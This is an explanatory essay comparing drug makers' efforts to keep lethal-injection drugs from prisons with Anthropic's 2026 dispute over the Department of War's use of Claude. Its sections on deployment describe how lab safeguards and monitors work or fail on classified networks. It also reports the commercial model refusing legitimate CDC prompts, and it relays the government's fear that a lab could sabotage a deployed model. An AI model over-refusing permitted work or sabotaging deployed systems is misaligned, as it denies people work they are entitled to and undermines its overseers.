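# Drug makers' refusal to supply executions, and what it shows about AI labs that restrict government use

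## The two disputes and the supply chains behind them

Most US executions use lethal injection, and the drugs come from companies that make medicines for hospitals. From 2011, many of those companies tried to stop prisons from using their products to kill, mainly by limiting who could buy them. Death-penalty states looked for other suppliers, hid the names of those they found, and in some cases changed the method of execution.

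In 2026 a similar dispute broke out over artificial intelligence. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by trying to shut the company out of federal work.

### How lethal injection works

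Oklahoma adopted lethal injection in 1977. Marris's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* recounts that Jay Chapman, then the state's chief medical examiner, came up with the drug protocol because he wanted something more humane than the electric chair or the firing squad. Other states copied it, although no panel of pharmacologists had worked on it and no journal had reviewed it.

Chapman's method uses three drugs in sequence. The US Supreme Court described what each one does in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), a case about Oklahoma's later version of the method. The first drug, sodium thiopental, is a barbiturate (a strong sedative) that puts the prisoner into a coma-like unconsciousness. The second is a paralytic agent that immobilises the muscles, including the diaphragm, which stops breathing. The third, potassium chloride, disrupts the electrical signals that make the heart contract. By 2008, at least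 30 of the 36 states with lethal injection used this combination.

The first drug has to keep the prisoner from feeling the effects of the other two. Those would cause intense suffering on their own, as The New Republic's *Lethal Injection Has Become a Testing Ground for Toxic Drugs* explains, and a paralysed prisoner cannot show it. So when thiopental, the first drug, ran short, states needed a substitute. Oklahoma switched to another barbiturate, pentobarbital, in December 2010. Florida switched to midazolam, a sedative that is not a barbiturate, in October 2013. Prisoners argued that midazolam would not keep a person insensible to the second and third drugs, but the Supreme Court rejected their challenge five to four in *Glossip*.

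Pentobarbital also made it practical to execute someone with a single overdose, without a paralytic or potassium chloride. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection* reports that Tennessee's current protocol uses pentobarbital alone to stop the breathing and the heart. The US Department of Justice's *Restoring and Strengthening the Federal Death Penalty* records that the federal government adopted a one-drug protocol in 2019 and executed thirteen people with it between July 2020 and January 2021. Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew the protocol in January 2025, citing uncertainty about whether the drug causes unnecessary pain, and the department ordered its return in April 2026. A prison using the one-drug method has only one drug to buy, which is convenient unless that drug's maker objects.

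No company developed any of these drugs for executions. Thiopental was a surgical anaesthetic. Doctors use pentobarbital against seizures and midazolam to relax patients before surgery, according to Fox News' *A closer look at midazolam and pentobarbital*. Prisons relied on the hospital supply and accounted for almost none of the sales. According to Marris, sales of thiopental for all uses made up less than a quarter of one percent of total sales at Hospira, the drug's only US maker. A company in that position loses very little revenue by refusing to supply executions.

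### From manufacturer to prison

Medicines in the United States usually pass through a wholesaler, or distributor, which buys from manufacturers and resells to hospitals, pharmacies and government bodies. *An Overview of the Drug Supply Chain* (2025), an explainer from the California health policy programme CHBRP, also includes health plans and pharmacy benefit managers in the chain, but they deal with payment and coverage and matter little here. Three wholesalers, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, handle roughly 90% of US prescription drug distribution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drug Wholesalers Elude Congress Scrutiny in Pricing Debate* (2023).

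Prisons are ordinary customers of these firms because prisoners need medical care. Cardinal Health supplies almost 90% of US hospitals, and *Cardinal Health, Inc*, a profile by the Quaker campaigning organisation American Friends Service Committee, also lists 17 state prison systems among the company's customers. Many public bodies, including prisons and schools, buy through MMCAP Infuse, a purchasing group run by the state of Minnesota with more than 13,000 members across all 50 states. The MMCAP membership form lists "Correctional Facility" as an option, alongside public health and veterinary care.

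The form also asks for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registration number that buyers of controlled substances such as pentobarbital must have. The number shows that a buyer is allowed to hold the drug, but not how the buyer will use it. The Intercept's *Medical Director in Arkansas Could Lose License for Acquiring Execution Drug* (2017) describes states buying execution drugs under medical licences.

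To a manufacturer, then, a prison's order for an epileptic inmate looks much like an order for an execution. For a while, the wholesalers did not think it was their job to tell the two apart. In 2011 Sister Helen Prejean, a death-penalty opponent, asked Cardinal Health to recall a drug that Georgia had bought for executions. The company answered that, as a distributor, it had no part in deciding how customers use its products. That May, according to Prison Legal News' *Psst, Hey Man, Need Some Execution Drugs*, Delaware's economic development director, a former drugstore owner with industry contacts, approached a senior Cardinal executive on behalf of the state's prisons. Cardinal later agreed to follow manufacturers' restrictions.

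Even a cooperative wholesaler cannot account for every vial. Diversion, the movement of a product to a buyer or use that the manufacturer has forbidden, can happen without any demand from prisons. When investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee traced 300 distribution chains for medicines in short supply, they found that in 69% of them the drugs had entered the grey market through pharmacies, which resold them instead of dispensing them. The inquiry did not concern executions, but it suggests how little a manufacturer could know about an injectable drug after the first sale.

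### From lab to government user

An AI model such as Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. What a lab can see and control therefore depends mostly on where the copy is stored.

In the simplest arrangement, the lab hosts the model itself. The weights stay on servers that the lab owns or rents, and customers send requests to them. The lab can watch this traffic and close an account. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes safeguards on the commercial version of Claude that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. These safeguards can also interfere with a government's work. In 2025, the commercial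 model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

Governments often get access to a model through a platform partner rather than directly from the lab. The partner is a company, such as a cloud provider or defence contractor, that offers the lab's model on its own systems. The Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in this way since March 2025. *When the Court Said Orwellian* names the software company Palantir as one partner through which the US military used Claude. The partner's role is roughly that of a wholesaler in the drug trade. It agrees to the lab's usage policy (the contract terms that set out what the models may not be used for) and deals with the final user. As a result, the lab sees less of how its model is used. Claude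 Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything.

The last arrangement is a copy of the model on an isolated classified network, with no connection back to the lab. It overlaps with the partner route, since a contractor may install and run the copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role there ends when it hands over the model. The company cannot see the prompts, alter the copy or shut it down. The copy does not update itself, and each update is a whole new model that the department and the cloud providers test before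 operational use.

At that point the usage policy is only a written promise, and the only limits that stay with the copy are those trained into its weights. Unlike pentobarbital, which has no built-in limits on its use, a model trained to refuse some requests may keep refusing them inside a classified network.

### What the suppliers refused

Hospira left the thiopental market in January 2011, after Italy, where it planned to make the drug, demanded a guarantee that none would be used in executions. States moved to pentobarbital, whose only US maker was Lundbeck, a subsidiary of a Danish company. Lundbeck wrote to Oklahoma to object, though its spokeswoman told Marris that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that". By July it had announced restricted distribution, under which a manufacturer sells a product only through approved resellers to approved buyers, for approved uses. According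 to the Death Penalty Information Center's list of company statements, other makers followed, product by product: Fresenius Kabi for the anaesthetic propofol in 2012, Hikma for phenobarbital in 2013, Par for the anaesthetic Brevital in 2014, and Pfizer in May 2016. The effect was uneven, but by the time *Glossip* reached the Supreme Court, a trial court had found that Oklahoma could get neither thiopental nor pentobarbital.

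The AI dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War told Anthropic that a new deployment would require an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two that had always been in its terms for the department, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them, and two days later Amodei publicly refused. He argued that mass surveillance by AI is legal only where the law has not caught up with the technology. Agencies, he said, can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department maintained that the law already sets the limits and that no vendor should have a veto over military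 decisions. On 27 February the government barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and announced that it would designate the company a supply chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it shuts the supplier out of covered contracts. The district court held these measures unlawful in August.

The two refusals rest on partly different reasons. Lundbeck said that using its product to end lives "contradicts everything we are in business to do", and no improvement in the product would remove that objection. Amodei's objection to surveillance is also one of principle. But he argued against weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, so that limit could lapse as the technology improves.

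"Boycott" fits these disputes only loosely, because it strictly means refusing to deal with someone at all, and most of these companies kept selling to governments while refusing one use. Zydus, a generic drug maker, says it is neutral on capital punishment and objects only to the use of its own products in executions. Alvogen came closer to a true boycott in 2018, when it stopped direct sales to prisons. Anthropic's terms for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and Amodei wrote that the company's "strong preference" was to keep serving it. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that contract limits of this kind are extremely common in technology. The district court used the term "secondary boycott", which means pressure on a target through the third parties that deal with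 it, to describe the government's conduct. Hegseth had forbidden every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic.

### What a refusal depends on

How much any of these restrictions can achieve depends on whether the supplier can see the final use, whether it can stop that use after delivery, and whether the government can replace the supplier.

Drug makers have learned late and by accident that their drugs were used in executions. Lundbeck's spokeswoman learned from reporters that Oklahoma had executed prisoners with the company's pentobarbital, and states often do not disclose why they are buying a drug. But an execution is a scheduled public event with a named prisoner, so the maker has some chance of finding out. A surveillance programme on a classified network may never become public, and a lab that cannot read the prompts would have to rely on leaks or on what the government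 tells it.

Stopping a use after delivery is harder still. Before Nebraska executed Carey Dean Moore in 2018, Hikma and Pfizer asked the state to return their drugs, and it refused, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Nebraska Pharmacy May Have Violated Drug Distribution Policies*. A lab that hosts its own model has much more control than a drug maker, since it can cut a customer off at once. But a lab has less control than a drug maker once a copy of its model is on a classified network. A state must keep buying drugs because they expire and executions use them up, while a copied model does not run out. The copy does fall behind newer models, so the lab's remaining leverage over the government is that it can withhold the next one.

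That hold matters only if the government cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. In the drug makers' case, states soon found a substitute. Thiopental disappeared from the US market in 2011, and states reportedly used pentobarbital in all 43 executions of 2012. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the department had many other vendors to choose from, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Yet at the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. His threat suggests that Claude would not have been easy to replace.

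## How manufacturers and wholesalers kept drugs from prisons

### Lundbeck's change of mind

In early 2011, Lundbeck believed it could not keep pentobarbital, which it sold as Nembutal, away from executioners. It sent letters to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop using the drug, but none had replied by mid-May, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. It also dismissed the idea of requiring distributors to sign end-user agreements that would have forbidden them to sell to prisons (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lundbeck U-turn in execution drug row*). In a statement posted on 1 June, Lundbeck (2011) said there were "no viable steps" it could take, "short of withdrawing the product from the market".

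Prisons were getting the drug through ordinary commercial suppliers, so letters to the prisons did little. Georgia's officials said Cardinal Health had supplied the state's drug, according to Amnesty International USA's *European Drugs and U.S. Executions*. Oklahoma bought it from a private pharmacist, apparently with cash. "He just obtains it and we pick it up from him," a corrections spokesman told Marris.

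Withdrawing Nembutal would have cut off both routes, but doctors use it to stop life-threatening seizures, so Lundbeck needed a way to supply hospitals without supplying prisons. PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* reports that the company cited a survey of more than 200 US doctors and pharmacists, 90% of whom said that losing the drug would compromise emergency treatment.

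Lundbeck changed course within a week of the June statement. Its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said the company would move to specialist wholesalers and add end-user clauses to its contracts, "even if we can't guarantee that it will necessarily work", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Producer of U.S. Execution Drug Moves to Block Use* (2011). Lundbeck told its distributors of the plan in late June and announced it on 1 July.

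*Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011), published by Hands Off Cain, an organisation that campaigns against the death penalty, reproduces most of the announcement. From then on, Nembutal would reach buyers only through a "specialty pharmacy drop ship program", in which a central supplier sends the product straight to the buyer, so ordinary wholesalers hold no stock that they could resell. Before receiving any Nembutal, a buyer had to sign a form promising that the drug was for its own use, that it would not pass any on without Lundbeck's written permission, and that it would not make the drug available for capital punishment. Lundbeck reviewed every order before shipment and refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. According to Corrections1, a news site for prison staff, Wiinberg also said the company would act against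 any distributor that broke the agreement.

Under this system, the manufacturer decides whether to fill an order before the drug ships. It bases the decision on who the customer is, so nobody has to work out why a prison wants the drug. Lundbeck was well placed to do this because it was the only maker of injectable pentobarbital for the US market, few patients needed the drug, and Nembutal, its brand of pentobarbital, brought in less than 1% of its global sales. Checking every order for a drug that hospitals use constantly, such as potassium chloride, would take far more work.

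Even so, the company admitted that it could not "make guarantees", since it had never sold to prisons directly. A hospital or pharmacy could sign the form and break its promise.

### What Akorn took over

In December 2011, Lundbeck announced that it was selling Nembutal and two other older products to Akorn, an Illinois company, for up to $60 million (Lundbeck, 2011). Under the agreement, Akorn was to continue the restricted distribution programme. Without that term, Akorn could have gone back to selling Nembutal through ordinary wholesalers.

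That commitment covered Nembutal. Akorn also made midazolam and hydromorphone, a painkiller that Ohio and Arizona had combined with midazolam in executions. Its first objection to those uses in the Death Penalty Information Center's list of company statements is dated 4 March 2015. That day, Akorn wrote to state attorneys general asking them to return any stock of the two drugs. The Associated Press found 15 states that had received the letter, including some that used neither drug, and several said they did not plan to reply. Akorn promised that neither it nor its distributors would sell the drugs directly to prisons. On indirect sales, it promised only that distributors would use their "best efforts", a much weaker commitment than reviewing each order.

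### Pfizer's system

Pfizer acquired its execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. Hospira already prohibited their use in capital punishment, according to WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*, and The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* notes that nobody had ever known Pfizer itself to supply a state with them. On 13 May 2016 Pfizer announced controls on seven products, which GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, listed in full:

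- midazolam and propofol, which sedate or anaesthetise
- hydromorphone, the painkiller
- pancuronium bromide, rocuronium bromide and vecuronium bromide, which paralyse
- potassium chloride, which stops the heart

The list covers every stage of a three-drug execution. It includes three paralytics, so a state could not avoid the controls by switching to another Pfizer paralytic.

Pfizer would sell these products only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers, on condition that they did not resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they were buying the drugs for their own use, would use them only for "medically prescribed patient care" and not for any penal purpose, and would not pass them to anyone else. Pfizer (2016) promised to monitor distribution and act on any breach it found.

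The patient-care certificate covers the risk that a prison orders a drug for itself, while the own-use certificate covers the risk that another public body orders it innocently and then hands it over to a prison. States had passed drugs to each other before. According to The Intercept, California received part of a shipment of thiopental that Arizona had imported in 2010.

Under the company's terms of sale from the following April, in Pfizer's *General Information* (2017), Pfizer decides at its own discretion which products to mark as a "Restricted Product" on its price list. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017) reported that by November 2017 the policy also covered diazepam and fentanyl, which Nebraska had just named in a new four-drug protocol. Pfizer could audit its distributors' purchases and sales and could remove a distributor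 from its list at any time. But the terms required no separate signature from government buyers. An agency certified that it would use the drug for patient care simply by buying it. A purchasing clerk could therefore accept Pfizer's terms without reading them, whereas Lundbeck's form at least showed someone the promise before the drug shipped.

Lundbeck had taken Nembutal out of wholesalers' warehouses, whereas Pfizer came to rely on wholesalers to keep its drugs from prisons. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Pfizer let hospitals in an emergency order directly some products that they could normally get only through wholesalers. In June 2021 it ended this arrangement and went back to shipping its "Prison Restricted products" only to wholesalers and distributors (Pfizer, 2021). The system therefore depends heavily on what wholesalers have agreed to do and how carefully they do it.

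### What the contracts required of wholesalers

These contracts are private, but a dispute over a shareholder proposal at McKesson brought some of their contents into the open. In correspondence published by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2017), a lawyer for New York State's pension fund described the clauses that manufacturers typically used:

- The wholesaler may not sell the drug to prisons.
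- It may not sell to secondary or tertiary distributors, or to retail pharmacies, since these might supply a prison.
- The manufacturer may approve every end user.
- The manufacturer keeps legal control of the drug until it reaches an approved end user.
- The wholesaler may sell the drug only for its intended purposes.

The ban on sales to secondary distributors and retail pharmacies matters as much as the ban on sales to prisons. Without it, a wholesaler could comply with the prison ban and still supply someone like Oklahoma's pharmacist. If someone diverts the drug on the way, the clause on legal control gives the manufacturer a claim to the drug itself, as well as a breach-of-contract claim against the distributor.

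The lawyer took this list from advice to manufacturers by Reprieve, a British legal charity that campaigns against the death penalty, so it may describe the ideal contract better than the usual one. Pfizer's published terms differ on legal control, since ownership passes when Pfizer hands the goods to the carrier, long before they reach a hospital.

Other makers added similar safeguards. One company, quoted in Reprieve's *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"*, wrote restrictions on phenobarbital, midazolam and hydromorphone into its standard agreements and asked certain purchasers for written assurances. It also supported serialisation, which gives each package its own number so that a company can trace it.

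A wholesaler has to apply all these rules at once. McKesson told the SEC that it distributed thousands of medicines from more than 500 drug suppliers, each with its own terms. The company was arguing that such contracts were ordinary business and not a matter for a shareholder vote. But with so many sets of terms, staff could easily overlook a restriction on one paralytic.

### Following one vial

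Suppose a vial of vecuronium leaves a Pfizer factory for a hospital pharmacy in mid-2017, and state prison officials want it for an execution.

A prison cannot buy a drug for executions directly from Pfizer, which sells restricted products only to approved buyers and requires government buyers to certify that the drug is for patient care. A small reseller that Pfizer has not approved should have none to offer either, because Pfizer's terms allow its distributors to sell only to licensed providers and to other Pfizer distributors.

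The vial goes next to a large wholesaler. If the prison orders under its own name, and the wholesaler's system restricts vecuronium by type of customer, the system blocks the order. But prisons also buy gloves, syringes and ordinary medicines from the same firm, often on the licence of a doctor who runs their medical service. An order on that licence looks like an order for patients. If it is placed by telephone with a salesperson who knows the customer and does not ask what the drug is for, it may go unchecked. Arkansas obtained 100 vials of vecuronium from McKesson in much this way in July 2016, two months after Pfizer announced its controls.

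A hospital that receives a vial from the wholesaler may use it on patients but may not resell it to anyone who might use it in an execution. Pfizer can't easily enforce this, because a pharmacist who gets a request from a nearby prison may assume that a prisoner is ill. In 2014 a Louisiana hospital sent a prison 20 vials of hydromorphone without knowing that the state wanted them for an execution. An official said afterwards, "Had we known of the real use, we never would have done it." A dishonest pharmacy could also sell the vial into the grey market, where Pfizer would have little hope of tracing it.

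Chargeback claims do give Pfizer one way to see who buys its drugs from wholesalers. Many hospitals buy at a contract price below what the wholesaler paid, and the wholesaler claims the difference back from Pfizer. To do so, it has to report who bought each product, how much and when, usually with the buyer's DEA number. Pfizer's terms require these reports at least monthly and oblige distributors to tell it at once if they suspect that a buyer is not keeping a product for its own use. Pfizer designed the rules to protect its prices, but it could also use the records to identify sales to prisons.

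Some kind of monitoring did detect the sale in the Arkansas case. McKesson says the manufacturer asked about it nine days after the order, but by then the drug had shipped, and Arkansas kept it. McKesson does not explain how the manufacturer noticed the sale.

None of these checks applies to a vial that a prison bought before the controls began. The prison made no promise about that vial and can use it until it expires.

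### How well the controls held

States kept carrying out executions with old stock for about two years after Lundbeck restricted pentobarbital. They used the drug throughout 2012, and in September of that year Texas still had enough for 23 executions. According to a Death Penalty Information Center fact sheet in the SEC file, Georgia's last 17 vials, enough for about six executions, were due to expire in March 2013, and the supplies in Texas and Ohio were due to expire in September 2013. The fact sheet also reports that in October 2013 Texas carried out its first execution with pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order outside the manufacturer's supply chain, and Ohio announced that it would look for a compounding pharmacy too.

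The states' turn to compounders is good evidence that the controls worked on the product they covered, because a state that could still buy Nembutal from a wholesaler would have had little reason to use a compounder. It is better evidence than the claims of the people who built the controls. For example, *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill*, by the charity Reprieve, says that states could no longer buy the traditional execution drugs, but Reprieve had helped to design the controls.

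Arkansas's experience suggests that execution drugs were hard to get, but that a maker's ban did not always keep them out of prisons. In 2017 the state scheduled eight executions within 11 days because its midazolam would expire at the end of April, and the governor, Asa Hutchinson, said it was uncertain whether the state could get another drug. A state lawyer told a court that Arkansas had no other supply of its paralytic and probably could not find one soon. He had a reason to stress the difficulty, because he was arguing against an order that would have stopped the executions, but the hurried schedule suggests that the shortage was real. Still, the paralytic Arkansas did have was the vecuronium it had bought from McKesson despite Pfizer's ban. Later in 2017, after Arkansas had obtained midazolam made by Athenex, that company also objected to the use of its products in executions.

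The known breaches are a minimum, since others may well have gone undiscovered. When Nebraska announced its four-drug protocol in November 2017, it did not reveal where it had bought the drugs. Pfizer and its subsidiary Hospira made versions of three of them. Without knowing the source, a manufacturer cannot tell whether a wholesaler broke its contract, a hospital resold the drug or the state bought another company's version.

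Pfizer's controls made no difference in some states. Texas told The Intercept in 2016 that it did not expect them to affect its executions because it was already using a compounding pharmacy.

### Why every maker had to join

When Lundbeck announced its programme, the law professor Deborah Denno predicted that states would find another drug and "repeat" the cycle that had begun with thiopental. They did, and dates from the Death Penalty Information Center show four rounds of the cycle. The middle column gives the date of first use for pentobarbital and, for the other drugs, the date the state's plan was reported.

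| Drug | State's move | Maker's restriction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentobarbital | Oklahoma, 16 December 2010 | Lundbeck, 1 July 2011 | About six months |
| Propofol | Missouri, 15 May 2012 | Fresenius Kabi, 28 September 2012 | About four months |
| Phenobarbital | Arkansas, 16 April 2013 | Hikma, 15 May 2013 | About four weeks |
| Brevital | Indiana, 18 May 2014 | Par, 28 May 2014 | Ten days |

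The gap shrank each time. Four cases do not prove much, but later companies could learn from earlier ones. Lundbeck's communications director, Anders Schroll, told The Intercept that the company had taken five months to rebuild its distribution and that no company had cut off supply to prisons before. Maya Foa of Reprieve, who worked with both Lundbeck and Pfizer, said that Pfizer had a much easier time because "the terrain is much more mapped out".

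Midazolam took longer to keep from prisons because several companies made it. Lundbeck could restrict injectable pentobarbital on its own because prisons had no other manufacturer to buy from. Roche objected to the use of midazolam in executions in January 2015 and Akorn in March, yet Arkansas acquired its supply that summer, days after the Supreme Court had allowed the drug's use in *Glossip*. Different companies' versions of a generic drug are interchangeable, so if nine out of ten makers refuse, a prison can buy from the tenth. Reprieve described the same thing happening across drugs, with states devising new combinations from the products of the few companies that did not yet restrict sales.

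Pfizer's announcement therefore mattered more than its own sales to prisons would suggest. In *Drug sales to American executioners blocked*, Reprieve counted 25 companies with approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make potential execution drugs, and said that with Pfizer all of them had now blocked sales for that purpose. The medical journalist Dyer (2016) gave the same number in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, but said only that all 25 had declared their opposition. The difference matters because a company can object to executions without controlling who buys its drugs. Still, once the last of the 25 had refused, a prison could no longer buy openly from any approved maker. It had to deceive a seller, find a careless one or leave the regulated market.

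The existing controls did not cover every possible source, because states could choose drugs that had never been used in an execution, and companies outside the 25 could start making the old ones. In January 2017 Florida replaced midazolam with etomidate, an anaesthetic new to lethal injection. Janssen, which created etomidate, objected that August, but it no longer made the drug and so had no sales to restrict. The Death Penalty Information Center's list also includes statements from AuroMedics in 2017, American Regent in 2018, XGen in 2020 and WG Critical Care in 2023. Some of the later statements, such as Baxter's, repeat older positions and are not new refusals. But The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection* later put the number of manufacturers involved at more than 30. Each new maker of a usable drug has to set up its own controls before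 a prison places an order.

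## How AI labs limit what governments do with their models

Unlike drug makers, AI labs can build some of their restrictions into the product. In its August 2026 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the national security version, has only some of them.

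### The three layers

Anthropic first trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which is often called alignment. Every copy of the model carries the effects of this training. But a model mostly has to judge a request by the text it is given, and an agency could break a surveillance programme into many small tasks. A request to summarise a man's messages or match two addresses looks much the same whether the man is a foreign spy or one of a million Americans in a database.

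Training is also unreliable. Amodei told the department in emails that Anthropic's two limits came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave". One worry was that if Claude were used for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The second layer is the set of real-time safeguards on the commercial service. The third is the usage policy, in which users agree not to use Claude for purposes "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". This resembles the certificates that Pfizer asks government buyers to provide. A policy can forbid a purpose that no filter could recognise from a single prompt, but someone still has to check whether the customer complies. On the commercial service, Anthropic can at least check the customer's traffic for violations.

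### What Claude Gov keeps

The district court did not explain how Anthropic trains Claude Gov, so it is unclear how many of the commercial model's refusals it keeps. Claude Gov's safeguards are much weaker than the commercial model's, since its monitor can only record risk scores, and only the government or a contractor could be reading them. Its usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 the policy allowed some kinds of intelligence collection but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

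The court found it undisputed that those two bans were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used the model.

The evidence for this came mostly from Anthropic, in a sworn declaration by its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The company had a motive to play down its control, because the government was arguing that it might sabotage a model during a war. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model. But the government had a strong motive to prove otherwise, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The appeals court, which ruled for the government in September on a separate exclusion order, also described the two bans as contractual, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.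 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Why Anthropic could not see or enforce

Anthropic's lack of control has two causes, which would each be a problem without the other.

The platform partner deals with the department directly, so it would probably know before Anthropic did if an official used Claude for something the policy forbade. But the partner would have to report its own customer, one of the largest buyers in the world.

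An episode in the court record suggests that it is awkward for a lab even to ask how a government uses its model. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported it. The record does not show what the concern was. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object. Michael still took the question as a sign of hostility and listed the episode among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. A drug manufacturer made a similar inquiry when it asked McKesson about the vecuronium McKesson had sold to Arkansas, which was an ordinary question about a sale.

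The other cause is the isolated network, which a third-party contractor manages, according to AIChief's summary of Ramasamy's declaration. Even a willing partner could not simply give Anthropic a live feed of classified prompts. If Anthropic learned of a problem, it could tighten a safeguard only by persuading the department to install a new model.

The department would also have a good chance of noticing any new restriction. The tests before approval use prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. If a model refused to help with a task the department cared about, the testers could reject the model or ask for changes. So a refusal that Anthropic trains into the weights can remain on a classified network, but probably only if the customer accepts it.

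A contract can influence people who are never caught breaking it, which may explain why the two sides fought so hard over the bans even if Anthropic could not enforce them. A partner's lawyers may refuse to build a system that clearly violates the partner's agreement with a supplier, and officials may not want to sign a promise they expect to break. Michael objected that the terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions only if the department called them in real time to ask, which he described as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the usage policies.

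### The refusals at the CDC

The opposite problem arose in 2025, when the commercial model refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The court did not describe the prompts or say which layer caused the refusals. The agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but its questions can resemble those of someone who wants to make a weapon.

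The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the CDC incident in the Anthropic case, but it is weak evidence that the company would interfere with government work. The district court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the company's fix. The court attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of a general commercial model instead of a tailored Claude Gov model, which implies that Claude Gov would have refused less.

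Lundbeck spent months building a system to distinguish hospitals from prisons. Safeguards on an AI model have to make a similar distinction for every prompt, and they will sometimes make mistakes. A health agency can wait for its supplier to correct an error, but a military unit in the middle of an operation may not be able to. This is a serious argument against letting a lab's filters block requests.

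### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Between February and April 2026, three of Anthropic's rivals reached agreements with the department for classified work. All three accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" clause, but they differed considerably in the limits they kept alongside it.

The evidence for each lab's terms also differs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of its contract. Google has made only general statements, and the wording of its contract comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. The little that is known of xAI's terms comes from a defence official who confirmed the deal to Axios for *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

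| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Cloud only | Classified networks, probably on Google's isolated cloud | Classified systems |
| Who controls the safeguards | OpenAI | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request | Not public |
| Uses the terms name | Domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | Domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons | None known |

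OpenAI argued that its deal protected its limits better than Anthropic's had, because other labs had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The district court later found something close to this about Claude Gov. OpenAI said that it would run its own safeguards, including classifiers (programs that sort prompts or answers by risk), and could update them after deployment. It also said that its engineers with security clearances would work with the government, and that it would not supply a model without safety training.

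If the system works as OpenAI describes, the company can see and block far more than Anthropic could. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI does not explain what happens when its classifiers block something that the department considers lawful. Anthropic's dispute began with a similar disagreement.

The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's summary suggests. The company lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. Under the contract, the model will not independently direct such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". So the clause forbids nothing where none of these requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's own directive calls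 for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that the public commitment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, closely matched that existing policy.

OpenAI says the contract would still require today's standards if the rules changed. But the passages it has published give a version date only for the weapons directive. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", which the department could argue means whatever policy is in force at the time.

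OpenAI also relies on cloud deployment as a safeguard. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, and it is not supplying models for such devices. This would keep the model out of a drone that has to work without a connection. It would not stop an officer from using the cloud version to choose the drone's targets beforehand, and the published extracts do not mention target selection.

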